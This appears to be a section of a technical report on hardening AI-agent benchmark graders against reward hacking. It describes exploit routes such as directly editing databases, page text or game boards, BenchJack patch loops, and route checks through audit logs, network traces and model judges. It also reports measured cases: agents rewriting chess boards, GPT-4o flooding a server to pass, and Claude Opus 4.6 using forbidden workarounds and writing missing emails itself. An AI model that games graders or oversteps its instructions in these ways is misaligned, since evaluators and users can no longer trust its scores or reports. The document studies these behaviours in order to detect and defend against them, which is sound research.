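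Wang and colleagues continued for up to three rounds on the four benchmarks at the top of the table. OSWorld and WebArena reached 0%, and the other two ended below 10%.

Across the ten benchmarks, the source of the grader's evidence best predicted whether patches held. They held best when the evidence came from a different user account, process or container from the agent's. In FrontierSWE, where the agent and grader share a container, the patches protected no tasks.

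Wang and colleagues noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test it by moving graders, and two benchmarks fit it poorly. MLE-bench moved its private answers out of the agent's container, which stopped the agent from reading them there, but BenchJack could still rebuild nearly all of them from public data. The paper accurately describes OSWorld both as well separated, because its grader runs on the host, and as impossible to defend with patches, because its evidence comes from the agent's virtual machine.

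### What a result of zero means

A result of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit in the patched benchmark. A different attacker might still find one.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar loop and then tested the result with stronger attackers. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, searched 102 command-line tasks for exploits and repaired the tasks until it found no more or used up its budget. Claude Opus 5 then attacked the repaired tasks with access to the grading code. It succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, down from 99.3% before the repairs. Luna may have run out of budget on some tasks while it was still finding exploits, so 63.1% isn't the failure rate for tasks where it stopped finding them. The result still shows that many exploits can remain after a repair loop stops.

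One OSWorld patch forces the score to zero on tasks whose expected value comes from the agent's virtual machine. This stops attacks from passing these tasks, but an agent that does the work correctly now fails them too. The tasks still count toward the total, which lowers the highest possible score. Until someone repairs them, it would be better to leave them out of the total and report how many there are.

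Another OSWorld patch requires an agent to take at least three other actions before declaring a task impossible. An honest agent that recognises immediately that a task is impossible and says so now fails, while BenchJack passed 29 impossible tasks by waiting first.

The author should therefore repeat the control run after every patch to check that correct work still passes. Zeng and colleagues measured the effect of such tests with one repair attempt per task. In one version, they accepted a repair only if it passed a review, known correct solutions still passed and a new agent could still solve the task. In the other, they skipped these tests.

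| Repair | Opus 5 solves the task honestly | Opus 5's attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grader, before the repair | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with the three tests | 93.8% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without them | 83.0% | 72.5% |

The untested repairs would have looked better on attack rate alone, even though they eliminated more than a tenth of Opus 5's honest passes.

OSWorld's zero is also weak evidence about direct edits. The first round of patches protected expected values, but the agent could still write the files and settings that the evaluator inspects. Wang and colleagues list this among the weaknesses that remained. The renewed attack used only the impossible tasks and didn't exploit this weakness. BenchJack also wouldn't count a script that correctly fills in the officers' names as an exploit, even in a benchmark meant to test spreadsheet skills.

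### Why an isolated grader still accepts route D

Isolation protects the measurement, but the task requires the agent to change the state that the evaluator measures. Cancelling order 1042 changes its status, so the author can't make that row read-only. If the agent can write to the row directly, route D still passes, wherever the grader runs.

| Protection added to the shop | Effect on route D | Verdict |
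|---|---|---|
| The evaluator runs on a separate machine | The database still contains "cancelled" | pass |
| The evaluator reads the order in a fresh session | The edit is on the server, so it is still there | pass |
| The agent can't see the expected value | The instruction gives it away | pass |
| The network allows only the shop's own servers | The database is on one of them | pass |
| The agent has no database login | The database refuses the command | fail |
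| The agent can use only the admin pages | It can't send a database command | fail |

The last two protections work because they make the shop's application the only way to change the status. The last one also rules out route B, which some authors would want to accept.

SplitBench has an example of the same limit. One task asks the agent to repair a project in Git, a version-control system, and the tests compare the contents of two files. An attacking agent found copies of both files in a folder left on the machine and put them in place without merging anything. It passed even though it had no access to the Oracle. Removing the folder would stop this attack, but the tests would still accept the same two files from an agent that had written them some other way. With access to the grading code, attackers passed 42 tasks without solving them, and 33 of those passes relied on weak tests in the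 original benchmarks.

Zheng and colleagues describe two passing runs on a task that involved grouping telecom records. One agent worked out the groups from the data it was given. The other downloaded the hidden labels from a public site and converted them to the required format. An isolated grader gave both full marks, because the submitted file doesn't record how the agent produced it. None of the isolation measures in their study closed this kind of gap, in which a result satisfies the check but the agent hasn't done the intended task.

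Restricting the agent's account closes route D in the shop, but this often isn't possible on a desktop. If the author wants a desktop run to fail because a script wrote the file, the evaluator needs evidence of how the file was written, stored where the agent can't change it.

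## Checking the route as well as the outcome

An evaluator can get evidence of an agent's route from five places: other records that the application creates, the browser's network traffic, the application's audit log, the agent's recorded actions, and the judgement of a language model that reads the trajectory. Whichever it uses, it should still check the outcome. If g(s_T) is the check of the final state and h(τ) is the route check, each giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is

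R(τ) = g(s_T) × h(τ)

A route check can therefore only turn passes into failures. It can't pass correct work that g rejected, and each honest run it wrongly rejects lowers the agent's score. Before adding one, the benchmark's author needs to know which correct work it would reject as well as which direct edits it would catch.

### Records that the application should have left

A check for order 1042's refund reads only the final state, but it gives indirect evidence of the route, because the application normally creates the refund record itself. The author can build such a check in four steps:

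1. Cancel an order through the admin pages and compare the shop's data before and after.
2. Pick out the changes that the application makes by itself, such as the refund, the stock count and the email.
3. Require each of them with the right value and the right count. For order 1042, that means one refund for the full price.
4. Reject any other change to the data that the evaluator monitors.

The check is strongest when the agent can't write to the extra records. If a simulated payment service keeps its own list of refunds on another machine, an agent with a login to the shop's database can't add a refund to that list. The check doesn't help when the application would have done no further work, as with the blank cells in the spreadsheet.

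The evaluator can reject correct work if it reads the records too early. For example, a shop might send its emails in batches every few minutes, so a correct run through the admin pages would fail if the evaluator checked the records before the next batch was sent.

*LegacyWorld* applies this design to 28 workflows in Windows programs, including software for dental practices, clinics and accounting. For each workflow, a task contract sets out the starting state, the goal state, and the changes the run may and may not make. The evaluator combines its before-and-after comparison with the agent's report of success or failure, which gives four outcomes. A valid success reaches the goal with no unwanted changes, and a valid failure leaves the monitored data acceptable, which usually means unchanged. In an invalid success, the agent reports success but has left something wrong, and in an invalid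 failure, it stops partway and leaves damage.

| Agent | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 85.7% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |

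These figures are for expert-written instructions. Each agent attempted each workflow once, so one workflow is worth 3.6 points and small differences mean little. In one invalid success, the agent reported that it had added a new dental patient and returned a plausible record, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890.

LegacyWorld would catch a direct edit only if the edit left the wrong set of changes. When the task is to update a patient's phone number, the evaluator compares two database snapshots and accepts only the intended change. An agent that wrote the new number straight into the database file could produce exactly that change and pass. The harness gives agents only screenshots and GUI actions, which makes such a write less likely, but the evaluator doesn't check for it.

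### What WebArena-Verified matches

WebArena-Verified, a benchmark published by the software company ServiceNow, uses a network trace to grade the requests that the agent's browser sent. The original WebArena compared addresses or inspected pages. In *WebArena Verified*, El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 original tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and repaired faulty checks.

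According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, each task has exactly one check of the agent's final response and any number of network checks. The response is a structured record in which the agent states whether its task was to retrieve information, navigate to a page or change something, and whether it succeeded. Navigation tasks and tasks that change something usually have a network check, while retrieval tasks may have none. A run passes only if it passes every check.

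A network check works as follows:

1. While the agent works, the harness saves the browser's traffic as an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a standard log of requests and responses.
2. WebArena-Verified converts the log into a list of events, each with an address, a method, a response status and the page that the request came from.
3. The evaluator looks for events whose address and headers match those in the task file.
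4. It takes the last of these and compares the remaining fields with the expected values.

ServiceNow's *NetworkEventEvaluator* lists the fields and their defaults:

| Field | What the evaluator compares | If the author sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The exact address, its beginning or a pattern | Exact address |
| Method | Whether the request reads a page (GET) or sends data (usually POST) | GET |
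| Response status | The server's numerical reply code | 200, meaning success |
| Headers | Details such as the referer, the page that the request came from | Not compared |
| Query | Values at the end of the address, apart from any the author excludes | Not compared |
| Form data | Values that the browser sent in the request | Not compared |
| Event type | Navigation, modification or other | Not compared |
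| Which event counts | The last match, or any match | The last match |

The defaults work for checking that the agent opened a page. Checking that it submitted a form usually requires changing the method to POST, and often the status to 302, because many sites respond to a form submission by redirecting the browser.

ServiceNow's documentation indicates that WebArena-Verified infers backend changes from the request and the status of the reply, and doesn't query the database. This isn't obvious from the paper's abstract, in which El Hattami and colleagues say that they "verify backend state for state-changing tasks". ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, which lists the changes from WebArena, says that the network check replaces the old page and database checks because "network traces now cover backend checks". ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows that the evaluator needs only two files from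 a run, the agent's response and the HAR file, and can grade them after the sites have stopped running.

*Web$hell* (2026), an outside paper on giving agents access to the web, ran 789 of the tasks and likewise reports that the evaluator checks final responses and recorded interactions.

### Why direct edits leave no matching request

Suppose the shop's author writes two network checks in this style for order 1042. One requires a POST request to the order's cancellation address, and the other a POST request to its refund address with the full price in the form data. The author expects both replies to have status 302.

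On route A, the agent's clicks make the browser send both requests, so the run passes. On route C, the browser doesn't contact the server, so the HAR file contains no cancellation request. On route D, the database command travels directly from a database program to the database without passing through the browser, so it doesn't appear in the HAR file either. WebArena-Verified would therefore reject both direct edits, provided the task has a network check for the change.

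Whether Route B passes depends on where the script runs. If it runs in the recorded browser and sends the same two requests, they appear in the log and may match, though the event type could cause a mismatch. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains that the evaluator recognises navigation events by headers that the browser adds when it loads a page, and a script's background requests carry different ones. If the script instead fills in and submits the page's own form, the browser labels the request much as it would after a click. If the script runs in a terminal, the server processes the requests as usual, but they don't appear in the browser's log and the run fails.

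An agent can also edit the DOM before making a genuine request. If it uses a script to enable a greyed-out Refund button and then clicks it, the trace contains a normal refund request. A well-built server would refuse a refund that isn't allowed, but if only the page enforced the rule, the run would pass.

The trace also doesn't show what the server did with a request. The evaluator can check the reply's status but not its contents, and many applications redirect the browser whether they accept or refuse a form. An agent that can intercept its browser's traffic might also answer the request itself, so that the log contains a reply the server never sent. The evaluator also misses extra changes. If the agent cancels order 1042 twice, the last matching request is still correct. If it also cancels order 1043, that request goes to a different address, which the evaluator doesn't check.

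A network check works better alongside a database query than in place of one. Route D passes the shop's status query, but the network check catches it because it leaves no request. The query is still needed to catch a refused cancellation, which does leave a request.

The HAR file also needs protection. In ServiceNow's quick start, the program that runs the agent writes both files that the evaluator reads. An agent with a command line on that machine might be able to edit them, and so could anyone who submits results.

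### Correct work that a browser trace misses

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) shows how a network check can reject correct work. The paper's agent, Baya, writes a complete program before seeing any of the site's content, so that hostile text on a page can't redirect it. The program calls the site's API instead of clicking through its pages.

When a task asks for a new post on Postmill, WebArena's forum software, WebArena-Verified may require a particular form request and a 302 reply. Baya can create the post correctly without sending that request from the recorded browser, and its own request may use a different address, method or set of values. The paper therefore kept WebArena-Verified's revised instructions but returned to checking the agent's answer or the state of the site instead of using the network checks. Graded this way, Baya completed 84.0% of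 106 Postmill tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 81.9% of 581 tasks across four sites.

Some tasks originally checked only the final address, which means little for an agent that doesn't need to open the page. The paper's revised versions require the agent to report information found only on the destination page. This checks that the agent obtained the information but lets it use any method.

A network check can also reject an agent that does use the browser. In a sample from ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the agent must open a store's order list, and the expected request includes the dashboard as its referer. An agent that enters the order list's address directly sends no referer, so it would fail this check even though it reached the right page. This requirement is reasonable only if the task is meant to test navigation through the menus.

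El Hattami and colleagues report about 11% fewer false negatives, meaning correct runs marked as failures, for the baseline agent they tested. But they changed the instructions, answer matching and response format at the same time, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the network checks. It also doesn't measure how many forbidden edits the new checks catch.

Anyone comparing results on the benchmark's Hard subset should check its size, because the paper's abstract lists 137 tasks and the software package's page, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026), lists 258.

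### Application audit logs

An audit log lists the operations that an application has carried out, usually with the time, the account and the record affected. A browser trace misses requests from a terminal, but the application can log every request it handles. The evaluator can use the log as follows:

1. Compare the database before and after the run, and list the rows that changed.
2. For each changed row, find a log entry for an operation that would have produced the change.
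3. Fail the run if a forbidden kind of change has no matching entry.

For order 1042, routes A and B leave a cancellation entry, but route D changes the order without leaving one. The comparison has to start from the changed rows, because an evaluator that only reads the log won't detect changes missing from it.

To keep the agent from forging entries, the application should send its log to a machine the agent can't reach. The database may also be able to log which account made each change. If the shop's application has its own database account, the evaluator can reject any status change made by another account. This check fails if the agent finds the application's password in a settings file and uses it.

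A check based on an audit log can also reject correct work. A shop might run a nightly job that cancels unpaid orders without writing the usual log entry, and an agent's run that overlapped with the job would then contain changes the log doesn't explain. The author should run the control several times and allow for such changes. The application should also write its entry only after the operation succeeds, because an entry written earlier could record a cancellation that was refused.

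### A website that records every transition

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* builds a similar record into the website itself. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on 10 self-hosted sites. Each site has an underlying model that defines its possible states, the actions a user can take and the result of each action. When the agent clicks or types, the page passes the action to the model, which calculates the next state, and the site redraws the page from that state. WebStep can therefore log meaningful steps, such as opening an item or submitting a search, without anyone labelling screenshots.

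The paper used these logs to find out why agents fail. Three small agents completed between 34.4% and 37.1% of the tasks. But UI-TARS found the right item in 49.2% of runs and completed 73.9% of those, while GUI-Owl found it in 43.3% and completed 78.6% of those. The strongest agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 85.3% of all tasks.

WebStep isn't designed to detect direct edits, and the paper doesn't test any. Its design would still reject route C, because changing the text on the page doesn't produce a step in the model. A direct write to the model's stored state would be harder to notice from the final state alone, but an evaluator could detect it by replaying the log. The sites are deterministic, so each state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule:

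s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

Starting from s_0 and applying T to each logged action gives the state the site should have reached. If the actual state differs, something changed it without going through the model. This check works only if the agent can't edit the log or call the model directly. A script that called the model would produce the same log entries as a series of clicks.

The paper's count of GUI actions might expose such a script. Its agents took between 1.5 and 2.7 GUI actions per logged step, so a run with many logged steps and hardly any clicks would be worth checking.

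### Rules over the agent's actions

A harness that carries out an agent's actions can record each one before executing it. The author can then write rules that fail a run containing a forbidden action, such as a database command that changes an order. Unlike the audit log, this record doesn't depend on the application, so it can also cover a spreadsheet file that a script edits. To apply a rule, the evaluator has to:

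1. Save every action, including commands that the agent types into a terminal and actions by any subagents.
2. Reassemble commands that the agent entered over several actions.
3. Search for forbidden operations on the graded data.
4. Check whether the operation succeeded, so that a refused command can be treated differently from a completed edit.

The rule should target the operation rather than the tool. A ban on opening the database program would fail an agent that only looked up an order number there, even if it then cancelled the order through the admin pages. A ban on Python would fail every run in OSWorld, where even clicks are Python code. Searching the agent's actions for words like "update" is also risky, because an agent may type "update order 1042" into an email to a customer.

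These rules miss whatever the action record doesn't contain. If an agent downloads a script and runs it, the record may show only the file's name. Saving a copy of every script the agent runs would help, but a script can fetch more code or build its command while running. Rules are therefore more reliable when the agent has a few well-defined tools, as in τ-bench, than when it has a general-purpose computer.

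### Model judges that read the trajectory

A language model can read a trajectory and decide whether the agent took a forbidden route, even if nobody wrote a rule for that exact command. The model needs the task's instruction, the permitted and forbidden routes, and the full record of actions with their results. The author should ask it separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it used a forbidden route, and require it to cite the action that supports its answer. If asked only whether the agent succeeded, the model may pass route D because the order looks cancelled, or fail route B because scripts look suspicious.

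A judge can use only what is in the record, and the agent's own account is the least reliable part of it. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review failed runs on 165 WebArena tasks. The reviewers relied first on the state of the environment and the task records, then on screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer. They used the agent's notes only to find evidence, because in some failed runs the agent had claimed to be nearly finished when it had missed a click or left a form unsaved. A model judge can prioritize evidence in the same order.

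In each of the four settings reviewed, 9 to 14 of the 165 runs were successes that the original evaluator had rejected. Counting them as successes raised the agents' scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The reviewers examined only runs that the evaluator had marked as failed, so the study doesn't show how many passing runs used a direct edit.

Anyone who uses a model judge should first test it against runs that people have labelled. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for automatic judges of web agents' trajectories. Gan and colleagues cite it as finding that rule-based evaluators can also undercount successes, so existing scores shouldn't serve as the labels.

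### What screenshots miss

A judge that sees only screenshots can make the opposite mistake and fail a completed task. To correct this, Shi and colleagues built the Interactive Reward Agent, a model that inspects the machine after another agent has finished. It uses the instruction and the first and last screenshots to propose conditions that should hold if the task is complete, then checks each one by reading files, running commands or using the interface. The reward is the share of conditions that hold, and anything above 0.8 counts as success. This means the agent can miss one condition if there are six, but none if there are five or fewer.

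Shi and colleagues compared it with judges that see only screenshots on 321 desktop runs:

| Judge | Accuracy | Passes that were right (precision) | Successful runs that it passed (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistRL, the best screenshot judge | 78.8% | 92.6% | 65.5% |
| Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 93.7% | 77.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from recognising completed work. In one run, an agent updated a spreadsheet from the command line, but the open window still showed the old values. The screenshot judge failed the run, whereas the Interactive Reward Agent read the file, found the new values and passed the run.

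The verdict also shows that the Interactive Reward Agent checks only the outcome, not the route, so it would pass the same edit in a benchmark of spreadsheet skills. The accuracy figures have a related limit, because Shi and colleagues took the correct verdict for each run from the task's evaluation script. If the script wrongly passed a direct edit, that edit would count as a true success.

The Interactive Reward Agent also agreed with people on 94% of 100 further runs. Inspecting a run with GPT-5.5 took a median of about 15,000 tokens and a mean of almost 60,000, compared with about 3,000 for a judge that used the same model and only two screenshots. The agent's GUI tools can also change the machine it is inspecting, so an evaluator should save the evidence before it starts.

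A judge checking the agent's route needs both the trajectory and the final state. The trajectory may include a database command without showing whether it succeeded. If the final database lists an order as cancelled, the judge still needs the trajectory to see how the status changed.

### How often a judge's flags are right

Even a fairly accurate judge can raise many false alarms when forbidden edits are rare. Suppose 5% of runs contain a forbidden edit, and a judge flags 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. In 1,000 runs:

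| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden edit | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other runs | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

Of the 83 flagged runs, 45 contain a forbidden edit, so only about 54% of the flags are right. If the evaluator failed every flagged run automatically, it would penalise 38 runs for an edit the agent never made.

In general, if p is the share of runs with a forbidden edit, c is the share of those that the judge catches and f is the share of other runs that it wrongly flags, then

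share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

With the same judge, the result depends heavily on p:

| Runs with a forbidden edit | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 20% | 85% |

For 90% of its flags to be correct when p is 5%, the judge would have to cut its false alarm rate from 4% to about 0.5%. The 4% in the example isn't unusually high. The Interactive Reward Agent with GPT-5.5 wrongly passed 8 of 169 failed runs, or 4.7%, although it was judging whether the task was completed, not the route taken.

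The judge is still useful for deciding which runs people should read. In the example, a reviewer who read the 83 flagged runs would find 45 of the 50 forbidden edits. Only about one in 180 of the 917 unflagged runs would contain a forbidden edit.

The author can also estimate how common forbidden edits are without treating every flag as correct. If q is the share of runs that the judge flags, then

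p = (q − f) / (c − f)

Here, (0.083 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) gives the true rate of 5%, whereas the raw share of flags is 8.3%. The correction requires good estimates of c and f from labelled runs similar to the ones being graded. An error in f matters most when forbidden edits are rare, because most flags are then false alarms.

### The four routes under each check

The table shows the verdict on order 1042 when the author adds each check to the shop's status query. The verdicts hold if the shop allows scripted requests to its application but forbids direct changes to the database.

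| Added check | Route A: admin pages | Route B: scripted request | Route C: page text changed | Route D: database row updated | Correct work at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, stock and email records | pass | pass | fail | fail, unless the agent forges the records | Runs graded before the application has finished |
| Requests in the agent's browser log | pass | pass if the log has the expected requests, otherwise fail | fail | fail, unless the agent fakes the log or a reply | API calls from outside the browser, unexpected paths through the site |
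| Application's audit log | pass | pass | fail | fail, unless the agent forges an entry | Runs that overlap with unlogged background jobs |
| Rule against database writes | pass | pass | fail | fail if the recorded actions show the write | Harmless text that resembles a command |
| Model judge | usually pass | depends on the judge and its instructions | fail | usually fail if the trajectory shows the write | Any run that the judge misreads |

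Route C fails in every row because the status query already rejects it. If the evaluator read the status from the agent's open page instead, the result would depend on the other checks. A missing refund, request or log entry would still reveal the edit, but a rule that covers only database writes would not catch it.

A sensible combination for this shop is the status query, the refund record and an audit log that the agent can't edit. Together they reject route D even if the agent forges every record in the shop's database, and they accept both clicks and scripted requests. On a desktop, where there may be no application log, the author has to rely more on recorded actions and human review of flagged runs.

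### Do route checks punish valid alternatives?

Route checks can fail correct work that the author didn't foresee, as reference sequences did. Baya's forum posts are an example. But this happens mainly with rules that require a particular route, such as "the browser must send this form request". A rule that forbids a route, such as "only the application may change an order's status", leaves the agent free to use any other route.

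Suppose three agents cancel and refund order 1042 correctly. One clicks through the admin pages, another runs a script in the browser, and the third calls the shop's API from a terminal. Under the required-route rule, the first agent passes, the second may pass and the third fails. Under the forbidden-route rule, all three pass, while route D still fails.

A rule that forbids specific routes still allows any bad route its author didn't think of. For example, an agent might open an administrator's test page and tell the application to mark the order as cancelled without refunding it. The application itself makes the change, so the run breaks no rule. A required-route rule would reject the run by default. Checking that the refund was issued would also catch it, so a forbidden-route rule needs a thorough outcome check beside it.

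The author can often avoid the choice by requiring something that every acceptable route has in common. All three correct agents send a cancellation request to the shop's server, although only two send it from the recorded browser. If the author records requests at the server, the third agent passes and route D still produces no record. The check must accept each valid form of the request, since an API call may go to a different address than a submitted form.

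An evaluator that accepts either a correct outcome or a matching request doesn't check the route, because a database write that produces the right outcome passes without any request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* used this rule for the agents that it compared with Baya, which could pass under its outcome checks or on the evidence of a valid network event. The rule reduces the number of correct runs that fail, and it suited the paper's comparison of agents with different interfaces.

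Some tasks justify requiring a particular route, such as those that specify a method in the instruction or test how well agents operate web pages. If the instruction doesn't mention the required method, the benchmark's rules should, so that an agent doesn't fail for breaking a rule it couldn't have known about.

The audit's control and direct-edit runs can also test a route check, provided the author runs a control for each accepted route. For the shop, this means testing the scripted request from a terminal as well as from the browser, because a check that accepts the clicks and rejects the database write may still wrongly reject the terminal script.

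## Finding direct edits in real runs and reporting the scores

An audit shows which direct edits an evaluator would accept. How much those edits distort a published score depends on how often agents make them without being told to. Most of the evidence comes from games, command-line work and security tests. For graphical interfaces, the evidence comes from staged tests.

### Models that rewrote the game

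In the best-known case, Shi and colleagues at Scale AI describe an agent that was told to beat a chess engine and edited the board until the engine resigned. The run counted as a win. Editing the board is route D in another setting. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Palisade Research had reported similar behaviour in 2025 in chess experiments with models including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1.

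*Winning at All Cost* (2025) found the same strategy in a simpler game, tic-tac-toe, where rewriting the stored board was the most common exploit. But its examples of this come from OpenAI's o3-mini under prompts labelled "creative" and "evil", so they are weak evidence of what a model does under a neutral prompt.

### Thirteen models on command-line tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* used a neutral prompt that asked the agent to complete the task with the tools provided and didn't mention cheating or oversight. Each agent had a command line, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task. The tasks belong to four families of six steps each: building a data pipeline, investigating service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing records from several files. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

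| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
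| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate covers six kinds of exploit, not just direct edits, and a run can count as both successful and exploitative. The most common kind, at 31% of exploits, is skipping or faking a required step, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did with its invented results and empty model file. Some of these runs wrote the graded state directly, but the paper doesn't count them separately. Another 24% of exploits used leaked information.

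The hard tasks offered the same exploits but took more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls against 12 on the standard tasks. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models. An increase from 0% to 1.8% isn't statistically significant for a single model, but the pattern across models is. Evaluator authors therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that uses no exploits on short tasks will use none on long ones.

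The smallest rates are hard to reconcile with the design. Ten instances of a six-step family give 60 steps per model, so one exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the paper reports rates as low as 0.3% for one family. The large gap between models below 1% and those above 10% is easier to trust than any ranking of the models below 1%.

### A crashed server that passed as a successful attack

CAISI, the NIST centre that published Hamin and Edelman's findings, uses an internal version of the security benchmark CVE-Bench that is closer to final-state grading. The agent must exploit a specified vulnerability and prove it by causing an effect on a target server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding, and the grader checks only for that effect.

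One task required a specially formatted request that would send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and passed. The server did go down, so this isn't quite a direct edit, but the grader again failed to check how the agent reached the final state. Several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, which suggests that the 4.8% rate reported earlier depends on the tasks as well as the models.

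Agents passed by cheating much less often on CAISI's other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, Hamin and Edelman found that agents passed by looking up the answers online in at least 0.3% of logs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, agents passed by consulting newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%.

CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to a Cybench puzzle at least once, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the test files, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. The rate of successful cheating may therefore be low because an evaluation is well protected, even if models often try to cheat.

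CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark. People confirmed every successful case CAISI reports, but its search may have missed others, so the figures are lower bounds and a poor basis for ranking models.

### Broken interfaces in Anthropic's tests

The most direct evidence about graphical interfaces comes from two system cards, which are developers' reports on their tests of a new model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic altered computer-use tasks so that the intended solution was impossible, and planted a shortcut that the user obviously wouldn't want, such as a hidden API or someone's login details. It then recorded whether the model took the shortcut and whether it used any other workaround without asking.

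Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it used other workarounds more often than earlier models did. It frequently got past broken web pages by running JavaScript or using APIs that the site had exposed by accident, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface. When a task required forwarding an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote and sent the email itself. When asked to tag an issue in a Git repository that didn't exist, it created the repository and the issue. A final-state evaluator that checked only for a sent email or a tagged issue could pass those runs.

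In the same test, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 used such workarounds even more often by default. A system prompt discouraging them easily reduced its rate, but Opus 4.6 kept using them despite such a prompt. A prompt rule that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

An unofficial online summary of Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview gives rates for what appears to be the same test. For a neutral prompt, it lists 34.5% for Sonnet 4.6 (page *Claude Sonnet 4.6*), and 24% for Opus 4.6 and 13.3% for Mythos Preview (page *Claude Opus 4.6*). For a prompt against hacking, it lists 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 3.8% for Mythos Preview (*Section 4a*). These figures are provisional because the summary's coding results for Opus 4.6 differ from those in the model's own card.

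All of these rates come from tasks that Anthropic made impossible, so they can't be applied to a benchmark where most tasks can be completed. Neither these sources nor the audits in earlier sections measure how often agents make forbidden direct edits in ordinary runs of WebArena, OSWorld or similar benchmarks. XLANG Lab counted runs that worked mainly through code or files, and Epoch AI saw models install libraries that replaced GUI work, but much of that work was permitted. Anyone who wants a rate for a particular benchmark has to review its runs.

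### What to keep and what to search for

A reviewer can't reconstruct a route from evidence that nobody saved, so the harness should keep these records for every run:

- the system prompt, the task and any rules about permitted routes
- every action and its result, including scripts that the agent wrote or downloaded
- the graded state before and after the run, and the evaluator's output
- the browser's network trace and the application's audit log, stored where the agent can't edit them
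- the versions of the benchmark and harness, and the tools and accounts the agent had

The reviewer can then search for signs of a direct edit. Each sign also has innocent explanations, so the reviewer needs to read the run to judge whether a direct edit happened.

| Sign | What it may show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A script changes page text or browser storage | An edit to the page or to the site's stored data | The script filled in the site's own form |
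| A database command changes a row | Route D | The task was to repair records |
| A script writes to the graded file | A direct edit to the file | The benchmark accepts scripts |
| A request goes to an address that no open page links to | Use of an undocumented interface | The site publishes that interface |
| A value changes without a log entry | A write that bypassed the application | A background job changed it |
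| The agent opens the checking script | A leaked answer, or preparation for an edit | The task allows agents to read the tests |
| A pass takes far fewer steps than others on the same task | A shortcut | An efficient honest route |

CAISI used language models to search its logs for cheating, as described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each reviewer model receives the full transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to flag and what not to flag. It returns a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI combines the judgements of several reviewers and reports cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

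CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then refining their instructions after people have checked the flags. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on hacking puzzles. A web or desktop benchmark's author could give them the control run for each accepted route.

Reviewers should search the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. Among models that show their reasoning, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of cases, so a search of the reasoning alone would miss the other 28%.

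Runs without flags also need checking. The paper's author read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flags were wrong, all for agents that had listed a forbidden directory without using its contents. None of the unflagged runs contained an exploit, but up to 5.8% of all unflagged runs could contain one, by the formula for clean samples given earlier. The average exploit rate was 6.5%, so the true rate could be almost twice as high.

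### Why a weak grader doesn't prove cheating

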